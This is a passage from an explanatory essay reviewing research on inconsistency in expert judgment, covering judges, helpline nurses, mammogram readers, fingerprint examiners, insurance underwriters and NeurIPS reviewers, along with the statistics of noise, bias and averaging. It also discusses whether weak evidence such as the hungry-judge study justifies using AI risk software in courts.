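Another order effect is easier to separate from scheduling. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that they were less likely to decide a case one way if they had decided the previous case that way. Meier and colleagues cite the study as evidence of the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. A judge who has just granted asylum may feel that the next applicant is unlikely to deserve it too.

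Suppose a judge grants 40% of applications overall, but 37% of those that follow a grant and 42% of those that follow a refusal. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, because 0.4 × 37% + 0.6 × 42% = 40%. The order of cases adds noise without bias, and some applicants are refused because the judge granted the application before theirs.

Such a study compares cases that follow a grant with cases that follow a refusal, so it doesn't matter when the judge stops for lunch. Differences between judges are also less likely to produce a misleading result. Lenient judges grant many applications in a row and strict judges refuse many in a row, which makes successive rulings more alike, so a tendency to alternate shows up only if it is strong enough to outweigh this effect. The comparison could still mislead if strong and weak cases tended to alternate on the schedule, and in asylum or lending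 nobody knows for certain which decisions were right. Umpires' calls in baseball are easier to check, because cameras can show where the ball went.

The parole data show the opposite tendency. Judges who had granted more requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one, which Danziger and colleagues used to argue that judges were not filling a daily quota of releases. Meier and colleagues found the same tendency after a single favourable ruling. The gambler's fallacy therefore can't explain the parole results, although it could be present but hidden if similar cases, perhaps from the same prison, arrived together.

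Not all judges become harsher as the day goes on. Meier and colleagues cite Plonsky and others (2019), who found that asylum judges deciding up to five cases a day were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. Five cases may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't refute the fatigue explanation, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the pattern in parole rulings holds in other courts.

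### Sleep, heat and football

*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews a wide range of other experiments and field studies that report influences on rulings from outside the law. Chatziathanasiou considers the evidence strong for some of these influences, such as political ideology in the US Supreme Court, but much weaker for the more surprising ones.

Later analyses have challenged two of the surprising findings. Cho and colleagues (2017) reported that American judges gave longer prison sentences just after the clocks went forward, when people lose sleep. The legal scholar Holger Spamann showed that the effect disappears if the analysis includes cases that ended without a prison sentence. Heyes and Saberian (2019) studied 207,000 rulings by US immigration judges and reported that favourable decisions fell by 6.55% on days that were ten degrees Fahrenheit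 hotter. Spamann could not reproduce that result in a larger sample. A third study, by Eren and Mocan (2018), reported harsher sentences for young offenders after the local college football team unexpectedly lost.

The weather and clock changes are good natural experiments in one respect, because no lawyer or judge controls them. But data dredging is as much of a risk here as with the surgeons' birthdays, because researchers can choose among many influences and many ways of measuring harshness.

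Spamann and Lars Klöhn instead gave real judges a fictitious case based on a real one, varying which facts each judge received. This resembles the noise audits described earlier. Any difference between the groups must come from the facts or from chance, because the researchers control everything the judges read. But the judges may take less care than they would in court, because their decisions send nobody to prison.

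### The case for AI in courts

The parole study has become a standard part of the case for using AI in law. Some American courts use software such as COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Critics object that such software may disadvantage certain groups, that its workings are secret and that judges may trust it too much. Defenders reply that human judges are biased too, and often cite the parole study as proof. Chatziathanasiou gives the example of the economist Jennifer Doleac, who used the finding in 2017 to argue for machine learning in criminal justice. He found similar references in academic articles, policy papers and opinion pieces. By October 2021, the study had more than 1,400 citations.

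He objects that weak evidence gives a false picture of the problem AI is supposed to solve. If judges left people in prison because they were hungry, almost any change would look like an improvement, and the software's risks would seem minor. If Israel handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the study, he argues, it would take on new risks without fixing any existing problem. He also objects that exaggerating judges' faults damages trust in courts, which depend on public support for their independence. A far-right German party has already cited hungry judges in a call for harsher sentences.

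Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that there is no hungry judge effect is too strong. Glöckner's simulations show that the original study overstated the effect, but they don't show that judges decide the same way all day. Meier and colleagues have since found a decline that holds up in some of Glöckner's tests. Chatziathanasiou's argument against AI is more careful. He accepts that human bias may be a good reason to use decision aids, and objects only to using the original study as evidence of that bias.

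Replacing the parole study with better evidence would strengthen the argument for AI, but more for some problems than others. In the newer parole data, if the judges caused the whole decline in approvals over a session, giving every prisoner the same chance as the first would lead boards to grant roughly 5 to 8 more requests in every hundred. That matters a great deal to those prisoners. But if the judges are tired, the obvious remedy is the one Meier and colleagues suggest, more frequent breaks, which cost little and carry none of the risks of software.

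The influence of the previous ruling is a better argument for using AI. A program that scores each case separately gives the same score regardless of earlier rulings, while a judge may not notice their influence and a break may not remove it. This advantage is smaller if the judge makes the final decision, because a judge inclined to refuse after a run of grants can overrule the score. If the judge always follows the score, this inconsistency disappears, but any error in the software affects every defendant.

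Disagreement between judges may offer more room for improvement than either. Chatziathanasiou cites a study in which judges appointed by Republican presidents gave black defendants longer sentences than they gave similar defendants of other races. A shared risk score might reduce such differences, but it might also introduce its own bias, because facts such as income or neighbourhood can stand in for race even when the software doesn't use race directly.

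So his main conclusion would still hold after the change of evidence. Proof that judges are inconsistent is a reason to test an alternative, but it isn't evidence that the alternative makes fewer or less harmful errors. To find that out, researchers would have to compare judges with and without the software on similar cases. Even that comparison is difficult for parole, because researchers can see whether released prisoners reoffend but not whether those kept in prison would have.

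## Nurses and mammogram readers over a working session

Nurses on a telephone helpline take whichever call comes next, so nobody can put the weakest cases at the end of a session, as may have happened with the parole hearings. This makes helplines a good place to test decision fatigue, the suggested shift to easier or more cautious choices after many decisions. The theory is that weighing up hard cases takes effort and prolonged effort is unpleasant, so a tired person puts less into the next case and relies more on habit. Choices should therefore drift in one direction as decisions accumulate, and back after a rest.

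The phrase "easier or more cautious" can cover opposite decisions, though. For a helpline nurse, sending a caller to a doctor the same day is both easier and more cautious, because the doctor takes over the responsibility. For someone reading mammograms, recalling a woman for more tests is more cautious, but passing the image as normal is easier. A researcher could describe either a rise or a fall in recalls as decision fatigue, so a fair test requires predicting the direction in advance.

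One proposed cause is "ego depletion", the theory that self-control draws on a limited mental resource. Earlier published experiments showed an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, according to Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*. When 23 laboratories repeated one such experiment with 2,141 people, they did not find the effect. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, doubts that the task, which involved crossing out the letter e, was demanding enough.

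### Scottish nurses between breaks

Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, favour a different cause, a gradual loss of motivation. They analysed 3,948 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's medical helpline, covering two shifts per nurse between 2008 and 2010. They counted a decision as cautious if the nurse sent an ambulance or referred the caller urgently to another health professional within 12 hours. Nurses made cautious decisions in 78% of the calls.

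The odds of a cautious decision rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, and by 20.5% with each hour (interval 9.1% to 33.2%). Over an average stretch between breaks, a little more than two hours, the modelled chance of a same-day referral rose from 75.4% to 82.0%, or about one extra referral for every 15 callers. But the total time a nurse had been on shift made no difference. The researchers concluded that nurses recover during breaks, and suggested that frequent short breaks could save the health service money.

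Based on its margin of error, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 18% per hour, but it would probably have missed a rise half as large as the one it reported.

A busy helpline could produce the same pattern without any tiredness. The researchers counted any gap of at least 15 minutes between calls as a break, so long stretches without one probably occurred mostly when many people were calling. At peak times, the service put urgent callers through first and rang the others back later. The study excluded all outgoing calls, 24% of the total, because nurses knew in advance that these were unlikely to be urgent. The remaining calls from busy periods were probably more urgent than usual, so nurses would have been right to refer more of them. Allan and colleagues adjusted for the hour of the day, which accounts for regular peaks but not for an unusually busy evening. They had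 no information about why people were calling, so they couldn't check whether calls in busy periods were more urgent.

### A registered report from Sweden

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested the decision fatigue hypothesis on 231,076 calls from the autumns of 2021 and 2022, handled by 174 nurses at three regional units of Sweden's helpline. The helpline assigns calls to nurses in a practically random order. Nurses rate how soon each patient needs to see someone on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately".

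The main tests use far fewer calls, because the researchers kept only the fairest comparisons. The first test covers 9,648 calls from the afternoon hours when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. By then, morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups answered the same stream of callers at the same time of day, and most nurses worked both kinds of shift on different days.

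The second comparison covers 4,940 calls around breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. It includes only nurses who took at least five calls in quick succession before the break and another five after it. The helpline was therefore busy both before and after the break, which avoids the main problem with the Scottish study.

Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and rely more on their personal default, the rating each nurse gave most often for that type of complaint. Under the second prediction, a nurse who usually tells callers with a sore throat to wait would do so even more often when tired.

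There was little support for either prediction. Morning nurses gave ratings 0.07 points higher than afternoon nurses on the five-step scale, equivalent to rating one caller in 14 a step higher. Their odds of choosing the default were 7% higher, with an interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. Nurses gave slightly lower ratings and chose the default slightly less often before breaks than after them, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

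The study was designed to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.5. In simulations, each of the four main tests had at least an 88% chance of giving clear evidence of an effect that size. Two of the same researchers had earlier reported an effect twice as large at an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients whom surgeons scheduled for an operation fell from 40% to 20% over half a day.

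The researchers summarised their results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In every test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. For the overlap between shifts, this number overstates the evidence. A Bayes factor depends on which effects the researchers considered possible beforehand, and here they allowed for a spread of 10 points in either direction on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4. If they had allowed for effects of about the size they were looking for, the result for urgency ratings in the overlap would have been roughly neutral. The intervals are a better guide, and they exclude an effect of 0.20 standard deviations on urgency but not a much smaller one.

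### Why the registration matters

A **registered report** is a study whose plan a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the results. The journal accepted this study's plan in May 2024, and the researchers got access to the calls only after that.

This matters because the same data contain a pattern that could be mistaken for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Many earlier studies used time of day to measure fatigue, but the mix of complaints also changes over the day, and chest pain is more urgent than a sore throat. Counting calls since the start of the shift has the same problem, as Andersson and colleagues explain in their supplement, because nurses take their later calls later in the day. The researchers had seen this in an earlier set of 203,100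 calls, so they ruled out both measures for their main tests.

Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows that the plan changed before the journal accepted it. In the first draft, the researchers expected fatigue to shorten calls, because nurses would ask fewer questions, and also to lengthen them, because nurses would think more slowly. After the reviewers objected, the researchers made call length an exploratory question that would not affect the conclusion. In the new data, calls were about 16 seconds longer just before a break than just after it, but about 15 seconds shorter among the tired morning nurses than among the afternoon nurses. Under the original plan, either result could have been counted as evidence of decision fatigue.

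Julia Allan, who led the Scottish study, and Mona Maier wrote one of the reviews. They asked the researchers to lower the maximum break from 60 minutes to 40, so that fewer periods of paperwork would count as rest, and the researchers did. It is therefore hard to dismiss the result by saying that believers in decision fatigue would never have accepted the test. But registering the plan didn't make every choice in it a good one, as the Bayes factors show. The researchers also had a fair idea of what they would find, since the earlier calls had shown no effect either.

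### Where the two studies disagree

The results are easier to compare in standard deviations, converted from odds ratios in the same way as for the parole rulings. Positive numbers mean that nurses made more cautious decisions after working longer.

| Comparison | Scotland: same-day referral | Sweden: urgency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before a break, compared with after one | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |
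| After about six more hours on shift | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) |

Six hours of calls made little difference in either country, and the Swedish estimate is the more precise. The studies' results conflict only on the effect of breaks, so the strongest part of the Swedish study, the overlap between shifts, doesn't contradict the main Scottish finding.

The Swedish test of breaks may have compared calls that differed less in fatigue than the researchers intended. It required only five calls in a row before the break, which take less than an hour, and a nurse might have had another break just before them. But the difference in fatigue would have to be tiny to explain the result. At the Scottish rate, a nurse who is just two calls further from a break should be about 0.06 standard deviations more cautious, and the Swedish interval ends at 0.02.

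Scottish calls also lasted 15 minutes on average, about twice as long as Swedish ones, and may have been more tiring. Neither study measured how tired the nurses felt, and both inferred breaks from gaps between calls. Still, the Swedish study compared busy periods with other busy periods, which the Scottish study didn't do, so the Scottish effect is more likely to come from the callers than from the nurses.

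### Reviews of the healthcare studies

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, including Allan, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Of the quantitative tests of the decision fatigue hypothesis, 45% showed a significant effect, in decisions ranging from diagnosis to prescribing.

If decision fatigue didn't exist and the studies had no other flaws, only about 5% of the tests should have been significant. The excess could also come from researchers and journals preferring to publish positive results, as they may do, or from the way the studies choose their comparisons. Many compare patients seen early in the day with patients seen late. If the late patients are different, the comparison will be biased in the same way in every such study, however many there are.

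The review graded the quality of each study with standard checklists and summarised the findings in words, without combining them into a single estimate. Grading can identify weak studies, but it can't remove the bias from their results. The 45% figure is a simple count, so a small study based on the time of day counts as much as a large one with a fair comparison. It describes what researchers have reported, but it is a poor estimate of how often decision fatigue occurs.

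Maier and colleagues criticise the studies they reviewed for defining decision fatigue inconsistently and measuring it badly. They propose defining it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier effortful ones builds up. Leaving caution out of the definition removes some ambiguity, but researchers would still have to establish which decision takes less effort. The review also reports that health professionals recognise decision fatigue as an important problem. Their experience is good evidence that they feel tired but much weaker evidence that their decisions change.

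A smaller review, *Does decision fatigue impact on surgical outcomes?*, found six studies that reported a link, two that didn't and one with mixed results. It concluded that each person has their own limit to how many demanding decisions they can make well. The differing results don't show this, because studies can also disagree through chance or differences in design.

### Mammograms in reverse order

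In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. They work through batches of several dozen women, typically without a break and at about two women a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol of a large trial. Psychologists have often found that people spot fewer targets as time goes on in laboratory tasks of this kind, such as watching a radar screen. They call this a **vigilance decrement**. If it happens to mammogram readers, both will be at their worst for the same women, because they usually read the batch in the same order.

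Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers detect more cancers when they go through a batch of mammograms in opposite orders. At 46 screening centres, a computer randomly decided whether the two readers would see a batch in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. The readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and in 0.87% when they were the same, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (−0.02 to 0.04). They also recalled almost the same share of women for more tests (4.14% with opposite orders and 4.17% with the same order) and disagreed about equally often.

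Routine records from eight centres had led the researchers to expect readers to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The trial's confidence interval excludes a gain that large. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where they could not.

The trial therefore suggests that reversing the order doesn't noticeably help in practice, but it is a less sensitive test of fatigue. Suppose each reader catches 90% of cancers in the first half of a batch and only 70% in the second, and a cancer is missed only if both readers miss it. If they read in the same order, they miss 1% of cancers in the first half (0.1 × 0.1) and 9% in the second (0.3 × 0.3), or 5% overall. If they read in opposite orders, they miss 3% throughout (0.1 × 0.3). Even with such a steep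 decline, reversing the order would raise the share of cancers caught only from 95% to 97%. That would raise the detection rate among all women screened by about 0.02 percentage points, a difference the trial could easily have failed to detect.

A separate analysis of each case's place in the batch is much stronger evidence. A single reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.99, 0.93 to 1.05), which rules out anything like the decline in the example. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, but the trial's design makes it more reliable than most. The computer assigned first readers to read about half of the batches backwards, so the same kinds of cases came early and late.

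The readers did recall fewer women for further tests as a batch went on, from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% at the 40th place. The trend over the whole batch was gentler than these two figures suggest. The odds of recall fell by 17% over 40 cases, or by 11% after adjusting for the women's age and earlier screening. Since the readers found just as many cancers, they were sending fewer healthy women for needless tests. They may need a few cases to settle on a threshold, though we can't tell from the trial.

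Whether that counts as fatigue depends on the definition. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines the vigilance decrement as a fall in either detection or false alarms. The readers met that definition because their false alarms fell, but their work was getting better.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so this analysis can't show what happens over a whole day. It is reassuring that readers found cancer in 0.85% of women both in the first batch of the day and in later ones. But this comparison wasn't randomised, and a typical reader examined only two batches a day. The trial also didn't record breaks, working hours or how tired the readers felt.

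### What remains of the hypothesis

These tests count against the claim that a few hours of decisions push trained professionals towards clearly easier or more cautious choices. Helpline nurses rated callers much the same after six hours of work, and mammogram readers found cancers at the same rate throughout a batch, although students' answers do get worse late in a long exam. A small effect on nurses is still possible, because the Swedish estimate for long shifts is in the predicted direction and its interval extends to 0.10 standard deviations.

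Short breaks have not been proven to improve nurses' decisions. A helpline could test this by assigning break times at random, which would separate the effect of rest from the effect of a quiet spell.

Andersson and colleagues go further and argue that general concerns about decision fatigue should have little influence on policy, in healthcare or elsewhere. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from one helpline, where software guides nurses through the symptoms and shifts mostly last six to eight hours. Fatigue may do more harm in longer shifts, or in tasks that people can skip unnoticed, such as washing their hands. But hand washing takes little judgment, so even solid evidence that nurses do it less as the day goes on wouldn't show that tired experts judge cases differently.

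The Swedish nurses differed from one another far more than they changed over a shift. A quarter of them gave the highest urgency rating to fewer than 11.5% of their calls, and another quarter to more than 19.5%. Part of that gap exists because some nurses work mostly at night, when callers tend to be sicker. But six hours of extra work had an estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which would change a nurse's share of top ratings by only about one percentage point.

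## The same case judged twice, or by two experts

*How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* analyses two datasets in which experts judged the same cases twice, months apart. In both datasets, follow-up or further tests had established the correct diagnosis. The Swedish helpline records can't show how often a nurse would have rated the same caller differently on another day, because no nurse took the same call twice.

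In one dataset, 102 radiologists in the United States read mammograms and decided which women to recall for more tests. Three to nine months later they read a second set that, unknown to them, included some of the same mammograms. The median radiologist reversed 21% of their verdicts on the repeated mammograms, and the middle half reversed between 14% and 28%. In the other dataset, 13 radiologists and chiropractors checked 300 X-rays of the lower spine for serious abnormalities, then checked them again three months later. They reversed about 13% of their verdicts.

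All the repeated mammograms came from women who turned out not to have cancer, so the figure measures how often radiologists switched between a correct all-clear and a false alarm, not how reliably they would spot the same tumour twice. False alarms were also unusually common in this study. The radiologists knew that the set contained more cancers than normal, and they wrongly recalled roughly 30% of these women. The English readers described earlier recalled about 4% of the women they screened, and a reader who recalls 4% of the same women on each of two readings can reverse at most 8% of the verdicts.

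In the spine dataset, the readers' median accuracy rose from 86% to 91% the second time, so some of their reversals were probably corrections rather than random changes.

### Why experts waver on some cases

The researchers explain such reversals with a model that the psychologist Koriat published in 2012. An expert looks at a case, picks up a small number of clues and goes with the majority. Each clue has a probability p of pointing to the right answer. With five clues, the chance P of a correct verdict is

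P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five clues point the right way. An expert who sees the case again draws a new sample of clues, which may favour the other verdict. The two verdicts differ if one is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2P(1 − P).

| Clues that point to the right answer | Chance that one verdict is right | Chance that two verdicts differ |
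|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 2% |
| 70% | 84% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 27% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |

In the model, confidence depends on how one-sided the sample of clues is. If a share s of the clues supports the chosen answer, confidence is 1 − √(s(1 − s)). That gives 1 when all five clues agree, 0.6 when four do and 0.51 when only three do.

In the simplest version of the model, all experts draw on the same clues in the same way. Two experts then disagree exactly as often as one expert disagrees with their own earlier judgment, so if an expert wavers on a case, colleagues will probably be split on it. The researchers argue that allowing for the fact that real experts notice different things and real clues overlap changes the numbers but not the direction of the predictions, unless the overlap is extreme.

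In both datasets, as predicted, the experts were more likely to reverse their verdicts months later on cases that had divided the group more at first. They had also been less confident in their first verdicts on those cases, even though they did not know how much their colleagues disagreed. How often verdicts changed depended far more on the case than on the expert, so a clinic that wants fewer reversals should probably start by finding its ambiguous images rather than its unreliable readers.

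Readers' changes of mind could have been unrelated to their disagreements with each other. Suppose some readers always recalled a woman for more tests if they saw even a slight shadow, while others did so only if they saw an obvious lump. They would disagree about many images, but each would give the same verdict on the same image every time.

### Cases that mislead most experts

The bottom rows of the table describe cases the researchers call "wicked", where most clues point to the wrong answer. Experts are expected to be as consistent and confident on these as on easy cases, but mostly wrong. Many of the mammograms were wicked, and the radiologists did judge them more consistently when more of the group agreed on the wrong verdict. The spine set had fewer wicked cases, so its results are less conclusive. None of the repeated mammograms showed cancer, so the wicked ones were all cases where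 most radiologists would recall a healthy woman. These data therefore can't show whether radiologists are equally consistent when most of them miss a tumour.

So an expert's confidence is mainly a sign that other experts would agree. It is a sign of accuracy only where most experts are usually right. The researchers assume this holds in most fields, and recommend that an expert who has given two conflicting verdicts go with the more confident one. In both datasets this worked clearly better than choosing at random, though in the spine set keeping the second verdict worked just as well. The model also predicted that the rule would reduce accuracy on wicked cases, but the rule made no clear difference there.

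### Fingerprint examiners

A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene, often smudged or partial, with a clean print from a known person. The examiner can conclude that the two came from the same finger or from different fingers, or call the comparison inconclusive. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) retested 72 examiners, each on 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners didn't know that the pairs were repeats.

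When the examiners had correctly matched two prints, they did so again in 236 of 265 cases, or 89%. In 20 of the other 29 cases they reached no firm conclusion, and in 9 they wrongly ruled out a match. They repeated 91% of their correct decisions that two prints did not match, and never changed one to a false match.

False identifications, which could send an innocent person to prison, were very rare. Five examiners made six of them in the first test. When four of the six pairs were tested again, nobody repeated the mistake, but four cases are far too few to show how often such errors would recur.

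Missed matches were more common. The 72 examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared, and when they saw 226 of these pairs again, they repeated the error in 30%. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same error in only 19%. An independent examiner would therefore avoid about 81% of these errors, compared with 70% for examiners rechecking their own work. However, only 47 of the 158 decisions that examiners changed on rechecking became correct identifications, and the rest ended without a firm conclusion.

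If missed matches were spread randomly over prints and examiners, a second examiner would repeat fewer than 9% of them. The estimate is 19%, which implies that some prints mislead many examiners, as some mammograms mislead many radiologists.

The fingerprint results also fit the idea that examiners tend to change their own decisions on the same cases where they disagree with one another. Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or medium, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. Other examiners agreed with 85% of the easier identifications and 55% of the difficult ones. When the prints came from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another.

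Changes in skill over the seven months probably explain little of the inconsistency. When examiners saw the same crime-scene print twice within days during the first test, they gave the same answer about whether it was clear enough for an identification 92% of the time, compared with 90% after seven months. Ulery and colleagues think that much of the inconsistency arises because print quality varies continuously but examiners have to choose between a few categories, so a print near a boundary can be placed on either side of it.

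The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, so examiners are probably more consistent in routine casework. The test also left out details of the criminal case, which might sway an examiner, and the checks by colleagues that a laboratory may use.

### Insurance quotes

The best-known evidence that business experts disagree with each other comes from an insurance company that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021). Its underwriters, who price policies, independently set prices for the same fictitious customers. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between their prices was 55%. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much the company pays out, it was 43%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much they expected expert judgments to vary, and the median answer was 10%.

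The percentage is the difference between two judgments divided by their average. If two quotes for the same policy average $10,000 and differ by 55%, one customer pays $7,250 and another $12,750. Scatter adds to the mean squared error in proportion to its square, so scatter 5.5 times as wide as expected adds about 30 times as much.

Some executives may have been thinking of how far one expert's quote is from the average, not how far apart two experts' quotes are. But this misunderstanding would explain little of the gap, because with normally distributed quotes, two experts typically differ by only about 1.4 times as much as one expert differs from the average.

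The Harvard Business Review article *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) had already reported audits of two financial firms. In the first, about 70 employees judged six cases, and two randomly chosen employees differed by 48% on average. In the second, about 50 employees judged four cases, and the average difference was 60%. Executives had expected 5% to 10%. Employees with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as the rest (46% at the first firm and 62% at the second). One of the firms may be the insurer from the book, although the figures don't match, so it would be unwise to count the book and the article as separate evidence.

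The audits are strong evidence that these firms had a problem, because small flaws in the method are unlikely to explain a difference of 50%. They are weaker evidence about experts in general. The firms are anonymous, and their managers wrote the ten case files. If the managers preferred awkward cases, employees would disagree more in the audit than in their daily work. Kahneman and colleagues also estimated that noise cost one organisation billions, but they based this on executives' guesses about the cost of setting a value 15% too high or too low.

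Critics of *Noise* have mostly attacked its other evidence. In *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with Sood that the subject is important, but that the book's recommendations depend on a selective and uncritical reading of often weak studies. One example is a claim that calorie labels influence people more when they see the number before the name of the food. Gelman also finds it odd that a book about unreliable judgment gives so little attention to unreliable research.

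The 2016 article has a similar weakness. It lists the time since a person's last meal and the weather among the strong influences on professional judgment, although the evidence from parole boards and immigration courts is much weaker than this suggests. It also cites software developers whose time estimates for the same task differed by 71% between two days. A post on Jason Collins's blog, also called *Noise*, points out that the 71% is a median, though the article calls it an average, and that the developers' first and second estimates still correlated at 0.7. The developers could tell large tasks from small ones, even though their estimates for any one task were unreliable.

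None of this undermines the audits, which measure scatter without assuming anything about its cause. Nor does the complaint that the idea isn't new. In *Signal failure*, Prospect's reviewer mocks one of the book's authors for claiming to have "discovered a new continent", when statisticians have long studied such variation.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran a larger and better documented test. They picked 10% of the submitted papers at random and sent each to two separate committees, which didn't know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers.

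The committees reached opposite decisions on 203 papers, or 23%. Because most papers are rejected, two committees would often agree even if they drew lots. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, chance alone would produce disagreement on 35.1% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore 1 − 23.0/35.1, or about 0.34. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6%).

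These figures slightly overstate the committees' agreement because they include 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and a withdrawn paper can't receive opposite decisions. Without those papers, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to about 0.31.

The committees agreed least on the papers they admired most. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 were on both lists. Reviewers on the two sides also flagged 23 and 22 papers for possible ethical concerns, with only 3 in common. They agreed on 96% of all papers because flags were rare, but the kappa is only about 0.11.

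Authors' replies to reviewers can't explain much of the disagreement. Authors knew about the experiment and could reply to both committees. In 50 cases they replied only to the committee that had scored the paper higher, which might have pushed the two decisions further apart, but the conference accepted only two of those papers.

The conference had run the same experiment on 166 papers in 2014, when it was less than a fifth of the size. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that rapid growth had made reviewing more arbitrary, a common complaint among researchers. The 2014 sample is small, so they could have missed a modest change in either direction.

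### What averaging can remove

An organisation that can't make its experts more consistent can ask several of them and average their answers. Take the valuers from the earlier example, whose estimates of a house price were 5 too high on average, with a noise of 12 (in thousands of dollars). If n valuers work independently, some errors cancel out and the variance of their average is 144/n. The bias stays at 5 however many of them there are, because everyone's estimate contains it:

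mean squared error = 25 + 144/n

Now suppose the valuers talk first, and the most persuasive one sways the others. Their errors become correlated, so the noise no longer averages away completely. If the correlation is 0.25, the variance of the average of n valuations is 144 × (0.25 + 0.75/n), which stays above 36 however many valuers there are.

| Number of valuers | Typical error if independent | Typical error if correlated |
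|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Very many | 5.0 | 7.8 |

Four independent valuers do as well as an unlimited number who have influenced one another. A committee should therefore collect its members' judgments before they talk. Most of the benefit of adding valuers comes from the first few. Cortes and Lawrence found similarly diminishing returns when they simulated a conference with more reviewers per paper.

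Asking one valuer four times would help much less than asking four valuers once each. In the earlier breakdown of the noise, only 16 of the 144 came from passing conditions, and averaging one person's repeated estimates reduces only that part. The mean squared error would fall from 169 to 157, compared with 61 for four valuers. This may be one reason a second fingerprint examiner catches more missed matches than the first would on a second look.

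For yes-or-no verdicts, a majority vote plays the same role as an average, and the table of clues also applies if each clue is replaced by an expert. When five independent experts each have a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 84% of the time. On a wicked case, where each has only a 30% chance, the majority is right just 16% of the time. Voting improves accuracy on cases that most experts get right, but it also overrules a lone dissenter who is correct.

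The NeurIPS scores suggest that averaging helps less in practice than in theory. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score from 2014 into the paper's quality (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness (0.24) and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper (1.27). After they corrected for harshness, about half of the variance in scores came from quality on which reviewers agreed.

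They take this to match the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores, because 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) is 0.50. But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two individual reviewers' scores. Each paper had at least three reviewers per committee, and the average scores of two sets of three independent reviewers should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The observed correlation is probably lower because reviewers of the same paper within a committee influenced one another, which the model would count as agreement about quality. Discussion doesn't seem to bring separate committees closer together. In 2021, the correlation between their average scores was 0.58 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.59 at the end.

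Kahneman and colleagues recommend a more radical remedy, replacing the experts with a simple formula. For loans, it might give equal weight to six or eight obvious factors such as assets and debts. A formula has no noise, but it applies the same bias to every case. In the house example, a formula with a bias of 5 would beat any single valuer by a wide margin, while one with a bias of 14 would do worse than a typical valuer. To find out how biased its formula is, a firm has to compare the formula's valuations with actual sale prices.

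### Error or legitimate difference

This arithmetic assumes that a right answer exists. The economist John Kay, in his *Book Review* (2021), identifies that as the central premise of *Noise*, which treats the world as full of right answers that people fail to reach. The premise clearly holds for some of the cases here. A woman either has cancer or doesn't, and two prints either come from the same finger or don't. If two experts give opposite answers, one of them is wrong.

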